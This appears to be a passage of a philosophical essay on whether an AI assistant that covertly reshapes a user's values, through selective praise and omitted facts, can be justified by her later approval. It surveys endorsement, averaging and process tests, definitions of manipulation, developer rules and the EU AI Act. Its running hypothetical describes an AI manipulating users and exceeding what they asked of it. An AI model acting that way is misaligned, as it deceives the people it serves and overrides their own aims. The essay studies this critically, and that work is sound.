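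The economists Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object to later approval on other grounds. They argue that it permits manipulating people for their own good, even where nobody has shown that they were making a mistake. Their example is a proposal that cafeterias use smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. Its supporters noted that customers were just as satisfied afterwards. But plate size may also suggest how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller plate could be introducing a bias instead of removing one. Customers could be just as satisfied in either case.

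Fabian and Dold would rely instead on what they call agentic preferences, which are stable, reasonable and autonomous and are associated with psychological well-being. People form them by trial and feedback. For example, a would-be astronaut takes up gymnastics and a course in astrochemistry, keeps skipping the gym but loves the course, and gradually realises from these reactions that research on the ground would suit her better. This is a plausible description of how people discover what they care about, and it shows one thing that went wrong in Maya's year. Her assistant controlled feedback of this kind, such as praise after a report and silence after a concert. But an evaluator who looked for the symptoms of agentic preferences might not notice, because the psychological theory that Fabian and Dold draw on defines autonomy as a *sense* of acting by one's own will, and Maya has that sense.

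### "I'll be glad I did it"

People also use the later test on themselves when they decide to do something because they expect to be glad of it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, first gives a case where this seems sensible. She should work on her paper tonight instead of going to a film, because tomorrow she will be glad she did. She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. But if she waits, she will be glad of that too. The same reasoning supports both having the baby now and waiting, so it must go wrong at least some of the time.

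Harman sets aside later gladness that is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence. Her gladness would be unreasonable, for example, if a drug led her to make terrible choices and be happy with them. One could dismiss Maya's gladness on the second ground, since her assistant selected the evidence, but she might still be glad if the assistant told her everything in December. Later gladness is harder to dismiss in Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority. Joining in peacetime would make her tougher and more deferential, and she would come to value being so. Nobody would have deceived her, and her later attitude need not be unreasonable. Harman still argues that her future gladness doesn't show that she should join.

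A principle she calls Reflection for Desires might justify such reasoning. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. The principle is modeled on deference to an expert. If my future self will have seen all my evidence and more, I should believe today what she will believe.

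Deferring to a later self is less attractive when that self has different values and not just more evidence. December Maya knows more about management, so January Maya would do well to ask her about the hours and the colleagues. But December Maya's preference for management over music came partly from a year of selective praise, which gave her no new information about either. The principle also assumes that someone can judge whether the later self is in a worse position to evaluate things. In Maya's case, that requires ranking her two sets of values.

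Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book on how to make decisions that may change one's values, discusses Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk, and she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will bond with that child and value having had that child more than having had any other. So she could truthfully tell herself that if she conceives now, she will be glad she didn't wait. Most people, including Pettigrew, still think she should wait.

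Pettigrew argues that the error lies in the comparison. If you are glad of a choice, your later values rank what happened above what would otherwise have happened. For Maya, this means comparing 9 with 3. But the 3 is the score a career-minded Maya would give to life with the orchestra, and she will never live that life with those values. If the assistant does nothing, she will live it with her earlier values and give it a 7. The decision should depend on comparing 9 with 7, and also on her present values, which score the change as a drop from 7 to 4. In Deborah's case, the later scores are equal because she would love either child as much, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie. He concludes that gladness is always a mistaken reason for a decision, even in everyday cases like choosing between a run and a film.

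### Asking at both times

In *Nudging for Changing Selves*, the same difficulty arises when someone else makes the decision. Pettigrew supposes that he is fairly keen to remain child-free, and that a government nudges him into adopting. Afterwards he loves the child, his values have changed, and he would assent to the nudge even with full information and unlimited time to think, so the nudge passes the test of later endorsement. Pettigrew still thinks a government that did this would have overstepped its remit, because nudging is supposed to help people pursue the aims they already have, and this nudge replaced his.

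The obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew would not have agreed beforehand, and neither would Maya in January. Pettigrew notes that nobody could really ask beforehand, because many nudges work only on people who don't notice them, but he doesn't think this is a serious problem, since the test concerns what people would say under ideal conditions. An assistant, though, could actually ask, and asking would change what it was doing. If it had told Maya in January that it meant to wean her off the orchestra and asked whether she minded, it would have been making her a proposal instead of manipulating her.

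Requiring earlier approval lets a person's earlier values block a change, so it protects the overworked man's belief that he deserves no rest. It does not protect every existing value, because people sometimes want to change. Pettigrew's book describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time, but would like to care slightly more about frivolity. His friend Gail strikes the right balance, and he knows that his preferences will drift towards hers if he spends more time with her, so he can approve of the change in advance. If the overworked man had told his assistant that he wished he could enjoy an evening off without guilt, he would have been in Giang's position, and he could have endorsed help with changing his values both before and after.

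Pettigrew objects to asking twice by describing a different sort of parent. Suppose a man slightly prefers being a parent to being child-free, and values both lives highly. If he stays child-free, he will always feel a slight regret but will value his life a great deal. If he becomes a parent, he will come to value parenthood far less than he does now, and the child-free life less still. He will therefore prefer parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, so a nudge towards it passes both times, although it leads him into a life he will value very little.

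In an example with invented scores, he rates parenthood 8 and the child-free life 7 today, but as a parent he would rate them 3 and 2. He prefers parenthood by one point both times. But as a parent he would rate his own life 3, and if he had stayed child-free he would have rated it 7. An assistant could do the same harm by dulling a user's enthusiasm for everything equally. Her preferences would keep their order, so asking which life she prefers would not reveal the change.

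### Averaging over earlier and later selves

Pettigrew's own proposal in the book drops the question of which option the person ranks first. He treats a person as something like a corporation, made up of a succession of selves who hold different values. Whichever self is making a decision acts as its chief executive, on behalf of them all. For each option, the present self should take the score that each past, present and future self would give to the life that would follow, and combine these in a weighted average:

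U(option) = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

U₁ is the score from the self at the first time, α₁ is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the present self also averages over the possible outcomes, using its own estimate of how likely each one is. The scores and weights can depend on the option, because different options produce different later selves.

Averaging gives the right answer for the reluctant parent. With equal weights on his present and later selves, parenthood scores 8 and 3, an average of 5.5, and the child-free life scores 7 and 7, an average of 7. He should stay child-free even though he would prefer parenthood at both times. Pettigrew defends this odd-looking result with a choice between two dinner menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then serves the sorbet.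 The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then serves the ice cream. You will prefer the ice cream whichever menu you order, but it is sensible to order the first because you will love the sorbet.

For Maya, the life without the assistant scores 7 whatever the weights, because her values stay the same and every self gives it a 7. Each self with the earlier values gives the life with the assistant a 4, and each self with the later values gives it a 9. If the selves with the later values together have a share w of the weight, the life with the assistant scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w.

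| Share of weight on the later values | Life with the assistant | Life without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.25 | 7 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7 |
| 60% | 7 | 7 |
| 80% | 8 | 7 |

The assistant's influence is an improvement only if the later values have more than 60 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew adapts an idea of Parfit's and bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected. A past self gains weight if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices, as January Maya has benefited from the younger selves who practised for years. Selves are also connected by shared memories, beliefs, ways of thinking and values. Because shared values count, the further the assistant moves Maya's values, the less weight the resulting selves have, and the less likely its influence is to count as an improvement.

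The result also depends on how many selves we count. Suppose we count one for each year, and ten of Maya's selves, including the present one, loved music. If all selves count equally, the career is the better outcome if she lives for more than fifteen years with her later values. If the later selves count only half as much, because they share fewer of her values, she must live with them for more than thirty years. The assistant could then be right to steer her at age thirty and wrong to do the same at seventy. This is defensible, since a longer future contains more of whatever the change brings. But it also means that an assistant could outweigh almost any objection from a person's earlier values by changing them permanently when the person is young enough.

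Averaging a 4 and a 9 assumes that the earlier and later scores are on a common scale, as the original +2 did, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether different selves' scores can be compared. The average also doesn't reflect how the person's values were changed. Because the overworked man has the same scores as Maya, the rule treats them alike unless the weights differ, and at equal weights it counts against the assistant that taught him to rest. One could put less weight on his earlier selves, but the usual reasons for discounting his belief don't depend on how closely connected he is to them.

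Pettigrew designed the rule for people making their own decisions. In a blog post three years later, he looked for a test of when someone else may nudge them, but he didn't propose this rule and left the question open. A benevolent assistant that applied the rule on Maya's behalf would set the weights on her earlier and later values and also shape the later ones. As under Parfit's rule of comparing strengths, it would then have a reason to instil whichever values would score highest. If it could make the later Maya give her career a 10, the rule would favour the change once her later values had 50 per cent of the weight, down from 60. Only the weight on her earlier values would hold the assistant back, so it would not be safe to let it choose the weights.

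### Endorsement as part of a good life

In the tests so far, a person's approval is evidence that an influence was good or a condition for permitting it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave approval a more fundamental role. Under his endorsement constraint, which some philosophers attach to objective lists, nothing can improve a person's life without that person's approval. Dworkin used it to argue against paternalist governments that want to impose better lives on their citizens. If a state made a man attend a concert every week and he thought music pointless, the concerts would not improve his life, so the policy would defeat its own purpose.

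The constraint alone would not rule out what Maya's assistant did, since it arranged for her to endorse the career as well as to have it. Dworkin anticipated this and added that endorsement doesn't count if the means of securing it reduced the person's ability to reflect on the merits of the change. Hypnosis and heavy sedation would clearly fail this test, but selective praise is harder to classify. Maya reasons as well in December as she did in January, but she lacks some facts about her old evenings and has fallen out of the habit of weighing music against work. If the assistant then told her everything, she would regain most of what she needed to assess the change, but she would still be assessing it by the values the assistant gave her. A cautious, benevolent manipulator might therefore pass the test by changing what people want, leaving their reasoning intact, and confessing afterwards.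 Ruling this out would require looking at how the person acquired her values, as historical accounts of autonomy do.

*Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2009) rejects the constraint altogether, arguing that for certain kinds of important mistake it is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. If a man who places no value on his health recovers from a serious illness because his family tricked him into treatment, it is hard to believe that ten more healthy years do nothing for his life merely because he doesn't value them. If the constraint instead covers only the central projects of a life, and health isn't one of his, then it permits the family's trick and a good deal of state interference with his health.

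The paper also argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible verdicts when people change their minds about the value of their lives. If Maya's latest view counts, the constraint has the problem that Petersen found in Sumner's theory, because her verdict on the past changes with her values. If endorsement at the time counts, her years in the orchestra were good for her, and so is her present life.

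Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appealed to integrity, the value of living by one's own convictions, but the paper denies that integrity supports the constraint. Integrity is also a weak defence against a manipulator who changes someone's values thoroughly. Maya lived by her convictions in January and, with different convictions, does so again in December. If the assistant had stopped halfway, leaving her with the promotion and a lingering love of music, she would have less integrity than she has now.

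### What developers ask of their assistants

Some of the rules that AI companies have written about their assistants' influence are endorsement tests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 accepts a user's reliance on the assistant if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. For this kind of reliance, it seldom matters whether the person reflects before or after using the assistant, because the assistant is unlikely to have produced their view on whether to learn programming.

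Whether Maya would endorse her reliance on the assistant "on reflection" can depend on when she reflects, and the phrase does not specify a time. In January she would not have endorsed relying on an assistant that was talking her out of music. In December, having reflected just as carefully, she might. A benevolent manipulator could therefore meet the standard by waiting until it had finished changing her values. Developers could prevent this by requiring that the user would have endorsed the reliance before it began, but her earlier values could then rule out reliance that she would later endorse. Asking what Maya would endorse with full information and clear reasoning leaves the same problem, because we must still choose whether to idealise the Maya of January or of December.

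The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test relies on the model's judgment rather than the user's, so Maya's changed values can't directly corrupt the answer. But an assistant that is sure it is doing good, and that Maya will thank it, may be quite comfortable telling her everything in December. The rule becomes much more demanding if the assistant must be willing to tell her at the time. Few people would keep using an assistant that said in January, "I am going to praise your reports and ignore your concerts until you stop caring about music." Praise may still work on someone who knows its purpose, but Maya would have had the chance to object first.

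A separate rule in the constitution, against creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, would stop Maya's assistant more reliably. OpenAI has a similar rule in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and they list concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis among the ways of steering. Neither rule depends on the user's approval, so Maya's objection in January and her gratitude in December don't affect the verdict.

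A benevolent manipulator could still claim to have no agenda of its own, since it wants only Maya's good. If "agenda" means the interests of the assistant or the company behind it, the claim is true and the rule does not cover the case. On a broader reading, the assistant acquired an agenda when it decided that a career was the way to make her happy, because she had asked for help with her life as she saw it, not for a different idea of success. The rule then applies to Maya's assistant. It also applies to the one that taught the overworked man to rest, unless he had asked for that change.

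## Judging the influence by how it worked

A process test judges a change in values by how it came about. Like the rules against selective emphasis, it doesn't depend on Maya's approval, and an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether her later life is better. Philosophers of autonomy have argued about such tests since the 1970s, usually with hypnotists and brainwashers as examples.

### Wanting to want it

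Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) looks only at how a person's desires fit together. People want things such as a cigarette or a promotion, and they also have higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. Only the first, who hates the craving and wishes some other desire would move him, is at odds with what he does. The second is glad of his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

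A manipulator can pass this test by changing what people want to want as well as what they want. If the assistant had only made Maya want the career, she would resemble the unwilling addict, but by December she is also glad to want it. Looking at still higher levels doesn't help, because an assistant that can change what Maya wants to want can presumably change her view of that too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, holding that if people identify with what moves them, it doesn't matter to their freedom or responsibility how they came to do so, even if a manipulator gave them a new character. This view has some appeal, since outside influences shape everyone's character, but it gives an evaluator no grounds for objecting to how the assistant changed Maya.

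Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the endorsement constraint) added a condition about origins. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he requires "procedural independence", meaning that influences such as hypnosis, coercive persuasion or manipulation must not have subverted a person's reflection on their own desires. He recognised that this calls for an account of which influences subvert people's critical faculties and which improve them, since a good teacher also changes how pupils think about what they want. Maya's case depends on that account, which is missing. To apply the test to her, an evaluator would first have to know whether selective praise subverts reflection as hypnosis does, and an evaluator who knew that would have little need for the test.

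John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) gives a more definite test. A desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to how it was developing. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, uninhibited, and free of self-deception. If Maya had noticed in February that her assistant praised every report and passed over every concert, she would probably have objected, so by this test her new ambition is not autonomous. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether a person who reflected on the history of a desire would feel alienated from it. In December, Maya might not, because she could decide that she had been drifting away from music for years and that the assistant had helped her see it. The later test therefore has the same problem with timing as the tests of approval.

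Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the case that best shows why it might matter how a person acquired her values. Ann is a philosophy professor who works extremely hard because, over many years, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things too, and publishes less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values without her knowledge and replace them with Ann's. On reflection, Beth fully endorses her new values. She is now psychologically like Ann in the relevant respects, so a test based only on their present desires must give the same result for both. Mele thinks Ann holds these values autonomously but Beth doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

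We can imagine Nina, who plays in the same orchestra as Maya and has the same prospects at work. She talks to colleagues who gave up playing, takes three months off from rehearsals to find out what she misses, and chooses the career. By December her values and satisfaction match Maya's exactly. Anyone who thinks that something went wrong in Maya's year but not in Nina's has to point to how they came to their values, because nothing else differs. This is a strong argument for judging the influence by its process, though it doesn't show that Maya's life is going worse than Nina's.

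Mele's idea of bypassing is harder to apply to Maya than to Beth. The brainwashers made no use of Beth's judgement, whereas the assistant influenced Maya through hers. She heard the praise, considered the facts she had, and chose the management course herself. The assistant's omissions bypassed only the judgements she would have made about the missing facts. A historical test also cannot require that people choose all the influences on them, because Ann's parents and teachers shaped her before she could choose anything. A defender of the test can reply that a small child has few capacities to bypass. That separates upbringing from brainwashing, but it does not settle how to judge the wide range of ordinary influence on adults that falls between them.

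### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of value

Nora Ammann, who writes about the philosophy of AI alignment, argues that people's values are malleable, that AI systems can affect how they change, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. She borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of an institution. She prefers to judge a change of values by the process that produced it, because the change also alters the standard by which anyone would judge the result.

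In her main examples, two people come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it at first and falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects there is something in it he has not yet grasped. He spends several weeks listening closely, goes to more concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members feel the same. Most people would object to what happened to Elsa but not to what happened to Daniel, and they can do so without any view about whether it is good to love jazz.

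Ammann explains the difference by how much the person determined the process and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel began for reasons of his own. They were what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a value that a person can sense but not yet fully appreciate. He could also have given up at any time. The cult worked by weakening Elsa's ability to act on her own reasons and to leave.

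A third character, Finley, has no view about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing him many videos about it, and within weeks he is obsessed. He did not set out to change, the company's commercial interests shaped what he saw, and the platform may have encouraged compulsive viewing. But nobody coerced him. Ammann regards the case as neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she offers her criteria as a starting point.

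Maya is closer to Finley than to Elsa. Nobody drugged or isolated her, but unlike Daniel, who set out to understand jazz, she never set out to care more about her career. She could have gone back to the orchestra or switched the assistant off at any time that year, but she had little chance to use that freedom because she didn't know that anything was steering her. The ability to change course should therefore count only if the person can also find out where they are heading. An assistant could meet that condition by telling Maya in March that she had skipped four rehearsals and spoken less warmly about music, explaining its own part in this, and asking whether she was happy with the direction.

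Ammann thinks AI systems could cause illegitimate changes without any ill will. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and it can improve its guesses by learning more about the user or by making the user easier to predict. In her example, a person who used to try new dishes ends up always asking for a burger and fries, and the assistant guesses correctly more often.

Ammann also warns of the opposite danger, that AI may block legitimate changes in values. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which people adopt an explicit measure of something they care about and gradually stop noticing whatever it leaves out. Students who pursue grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity and wisdom, which grades measure poorly. An assistant that suggested hobbies by matching them to a user's existing values would have a similar effect, because the user would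 seldom encounter anything that could change those values. Ammann regards this as a harm in itself, because the freedom to shape one's life includes the freedom to revise what one wants from it.

Because of this danger, it is safer for a developer to give a record of Maya's January goals to an evaluator as evidence than to the assistant as a target. If the assistant chose its suggestions to match that record, it would push her back towards her January self all year. It would do the same to Nina, whose change of mind was her own.

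### Objections to the criterion of self-determination

Readers of Ammann's proposal have raised several objections. One reader began with the idea that a change in values is illegitimate if something physically rearranges the brain without the person's reasoning playing a part. By this rule, the changes heroin causes are illegitimate, but so are those caused by antidepressants, which can change what a patient cares about. If we add that taking a drug voluntarily makes the change legitimate, then a rare and terrible effect that nobody foresaw also counts as legitimate.

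Ammann's criteria handle the ordinary patient fairly well. Someone who seeks treatment, knows the common risks and can stop taking the tablets is directing the process, even though the tablets don't work by argument. The unlucky patient's case shows only that a legitimate process can end badly. If the doctor knew of the risk and concealed it, the process was defective. Severe depression is a harder case, because the illness may have damaged the capacity for self-direction that treatment would restore. A rule requiring full self-direction beforehand would deny treatment to those who most need it.

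The same reader described a pill that pays a million dollars and makes the person who takes it slightly more murderous, and so slightly more willing to take another. The person takes each pill voluntarily and nobody would prevent them from stopping, but each one weakens their wish to stop. A series of small free choices may thus lead to a character the person would have found horrifying at the start. Maya's year followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Each free weekend she chose the course or the extra report, and each choice made the next one easier. For Ammann's account, this means that a person's ability to stop includes their inclination to use it. An evaluator would then have to check the whole sequence, since no single step looks objectionable.

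Another reader suggested that a change can be illegitimate and still acceptable. Crossing a hanging bridge may be safe only if you don't stop halfway, and some changes of character may be like that. If a person would approve of such a change now, and would still approve if they knew much more, the lack of an exit seems a poor reason to forbid it. Part of the answer is that people can choose to bind themselves. A man who enters a clinic that will keep his phone for 30 days has chosen to give up the ability to change course. If he had a fair idea of what would follow when he chose, he still determined the process.

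This answer doesn't cover changes that nobody chose. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful. She would not press it, because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes, and because it is unclear what a better-informed version of a person would accept, or whether there is only one such version. The overworked man's case is similar on a smaller scale. His assistant steered him without his knowledge, so the change was illegitimate by her standard, although most people are glad of it. A process test can explain why an open method would have been better, but it cannot show that he should regret the result.

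A more radical critic denied that people's basic values should change at all. On this view, when our values seem to change, we have usually just changed our opinion of what serves some deeper value, and that deeper value should always be protected. Perhaps Maya always wanted to do something difficult well, and the orchestra was one way of doing it. But the critic admitted that people don't separate their ultimate values from the rest very clearly. If so, the assistant can describe almost any loss as a new route to the same deep aim. "Something difficult", for example, is vague enough to cover management.

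### Manipulation by someone who means well

Ammann's account concerns the person whose values change. An evaluator can also ask whether the influencer's conduct was manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares the main definitions of manipulation by looking for cases they wrongly include or leave out. The table adds what each definition implies for Maya's assistant.

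| Influence is manipulative if | A case that causes trouble | Maya's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| the target does not notice it, or could not easily notice it | House-hunters know why the agent has baked biscuits, and the smell still works on them | Partly, since she hears the praise but not the omissions |
| it bypasses conscious deliberation | Accepting what a reliable witness tells us can also bypass deliberation | Unclear, since she does weigh the facts she has |
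| the influencer intends the target to form a mistaken belief, desire or emotion | A website owner lets software choose whichever design sells most, and intends no mistake | No, if it sincerely thinks the career is right for her |
| the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method | Many AI systems may fall under it | Yes |

The third row matters most for a benevolent manipulator. Fraudsters know that the belief they are planting is false, but Maya's assistant may be convinced that she would do well to care less about music. If so, it sincerely believes it is leading her towards a correct attitude, and a definition of manipulation that requires an intention to trick would not cover it.

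Klenk's own definition, the indifference view, avoids this result. Klenk (2024) points out in *Rethinking Manipulation* that manipulation can have a good or bad goal. The manipulator is indifferent only to whether the method shows people reasons, and can still care deeply about the person and plan the influence thoroughly. The assistant's benevolent aim therefore doesn't settle whether it manipulated anyone, because the definition concerns how it chose its words. The definition also doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A video service that recommends whatever will keep people watching has that function whether or not an engineer wanted to exploit anybody.

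Klenk suggests comparing the influencer's method with the one it would have chosen to reveal reasons. If Maya's assistant had been trying to help her decide what to do on a tired evening, it would have mentioned the cheerful journey home as well as the long drive. The overworked man's assistant was just as selective. Both assistants were manipulating, and the better outcome in one case doesn't change that.

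An advantage of the comparison over asking people to approve is that an evaluator can apply it to each conversation, using the values the person held at that moment. On a January evening, Maya's cheerfulness after rehearsals was a strong reason to go, whatever she thinks of it in December. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant could be candid in every conversation while choosing which subjects to bring up, and the conversations could still add up to a large change.

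Indifference is also hard to see in a transcript. Klenk discusses the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks such arguments will win the election. On the indifference view she is manipulating them, though an honest politician might deliver the same speech. A sentence such as "you promised to give it to me" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. Researchers who count manipulative phrases and measure how far beliefs move are therefore measuring something related to manipulation in Klenk's sense, but not manipulation itself. To identify manipulation, they would need to know why the system produced those words, which for a trained model means knowing what its training rewarded. If the training rewarded satisfaction alone, even the assistant's fair-minded answers might count as manipulative. Klenk acknowledges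 that the view risks labelling too many AI systems as manipulative, and that the ideal of revealing reasons needs a fuller account.

Calling the assistant manipulative also doesn't settle how much that matters. Klenk lists when and why manipulation is bad as a separate question, and someone could accept his definition and still think the man's assistant did the right thing.

### Whether the distinction rests on a mistake about free will

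The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that definitions of this kind can do what AI developers need. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that our idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of the mind. We experience our choices as starting with us, with no earlier cause. When someone does something, we trace the causes back only until we reach a free will. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, we trace the act to Bob and say that Bob manipulated him. But every act has earlier causes, since hunger, upbringing, the weather and other people all help to cause what anyone wants. The tracing has no natural place to stop, so we have no principled line between advising people and manipulating them.

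Byrnes adds that we often call influence "counsel" when it seems good to us and "manipulation" when it seems bad. He thinks the judgement should at least be made before the influence happens, because a brainwashed person is by definition happy with the result.

His argument is most troubling for an assistant that predicts people very well. Suppose Maya's assistant mentions both the drive and the cheerful journey home. It may know that she will go to rehearsal if it mentions the cheerfulness last and stay at home if it mentions the drive last. It has to use some order, so "leaving the decision to her" means less than it would for a friend who couldn't predict her choice. Byrnes expects that as systems model people better, they will come to see human choices as one more process that responds to interventions. He also expects that an AI with a strong goal and a wish not to manipulate would pursue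 the goal and call its methods helpful counsel, much as persuasive people tend to do.

The process tests described above can survive much of this, because they don't need an uncaused self. Nina's and Maya's decisions both had causes, but those causes responded to different things. If playing had turned out to matter more to Nina than she expected, three months without rehearsals would have shown her that, and she would have gone back. The assistant's praise would have continued either way. An evaluator can investigate this difference without any view about free will. The same is true of Klenk's question about why an influencer chose its method, and of the observation that leaving out half the relevant facts gives people a false picture of their options.

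Byrnes considers a proposal close to Klenk's, under which an AI would give people relevant information but would not optimise for what they end up wanting. He thinks it fits our intuitions well and has much in its favour, but he rejects it because a good explainer has to care whether people understand. He wants AI to notice when researchers are confused and work out how to clear up the confusion, and changing what people believe often changes what they want. A partial reply is that an assistant can aim at Maya's understanding without aiming at her choice. It could make sure she knows how many evenings a promotion would take up, and have no preference about whether she accepts. This reply is weaker when the assistant is mistaken, because a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory also wants people to understand and uses the same patient methods as a good teacher.

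His purpose is also narrower than an evaluator's. He wants a concept precise enough to build into the motives of a future, very capable AI and to keep restraining it as it learns more. Courts and parents manage with much less precise concepts. His argument gives a reason not to entrust the distinction to the assistant itself, but it leaves room for other people to apply it.

Byrnes also considers letting an AI learn from human judgement which interactions are acceptable. He worries that an AI with goals of its own could gradually shift the norms behind those judgements over years. If most people had assistants like Maya's, evaluators might come to see selective praise as a normal part of good service and stop marking it as manipulation. A process test avoids relying on Maya's changed values, but it still relies on the values of whoever applies it, which AI could also have changed.

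### A ban that requires significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI practices using a test of both process and outcome. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. First, a company puts the system on the market, into service or into use. Second, the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, these techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or result in such distortion, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Fourth, the distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

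If a company sold Maya's assistant in Europe, the assistant would plausibly meet the first three conditions. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people overlook other content, and the Commission mentions influence on how values form as well as on decisions. True statements are no defence in themselves, since the guidelines cite European consumer protection case law that says accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. To make an informed decision, people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might affect their behaviour. Maya knew only some of the risks and benefits, and nothing about how the assistant might affect her behaviour. Without the assistant, she would have gone on playing.

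The AI probably falls outside the ban because of the fourth condition, significant harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines place applications that "are not reasonably likely to cause significant harms" in principle outside the ban. So Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover manipulation that causes no significant harm and is not likely to, even if it succeeds completely in changing what someone values. The Commission also wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*. A court could therefore take a different view of what counts as harm, but it could hardly ignore the harm requirement, which is in the Act itself.

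The assistant's kind intentions do not affect this result. Under the Commission's guidelines, neither the provider, the deployer nor the system need intend harm, and the ban can apply where a system has learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone wanting it to. The ban would therefore depend on whether a manipulative assistant was likely to cause significant harm, such as ruining its users' health, however benevolent or cynical it was. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) misreads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or deployer intend significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's benefit might be allowed.

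Escaping the ban doesn't make the assistant's conduct acceptable in the Commission's terms. DLA Piper quotes the Commission's account of lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". Maya's assistant explained neither. Other laws may apply, because the Act leaves them in force. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices cover misleading conduct likely to lead consumers into transactions they would not otherwise have made. If the assistant's maker had steered Maya into buying its own management course, those rules might apply. They fit her decision to stop playing much less well, because she bought nothing.

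Without the harm condition, the ban could extend to a fitness app that praises its users a little too warmly. But in cases like Maya's, the condition requires a regulator to decide whether she is worse off, the judgement a process test was meant to avoid. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that regulators should consider its severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Maya's health is good and her salary has risen. Losing her love of music might count as psychological harm by the values she held in January, but in December she is not distressed and would deny that she had lost anything important. The loss may last for the rest of her life, yet she could rejoin the orchestra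 next week if she wanted to.

She is also unlikely to complain. The Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a violation complain to the national authority, so the conductor could do it instead. He could show the authority the assistant's messages and describe how much she used to love playing, but he would still have to persuade it that she had suffered significant harm.

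## Reflective equilibrium and the idealised self

If the conductor did complain, the authority might ask Maya to think carefully about her year before it decided whether she had lost anything important. Philosophers have described what such thinking involves, and some define a person's good as whatever the person would want after it. If careful reflection led Maya to the same conclusion whichever values she started from, an evaluator would not have to choose between her January values and her December values.

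### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the basic procedure in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of inference. When a rule permits an inference we can't accept, we change the rule, and when an inference breaks a rule we won't give up, we reject the inference. John Rawls applied the procedure to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the procedure is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

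People begin with their considered judgements, the opinions they hold when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. They then look for general principles that account for these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until their principles and judgements agree.

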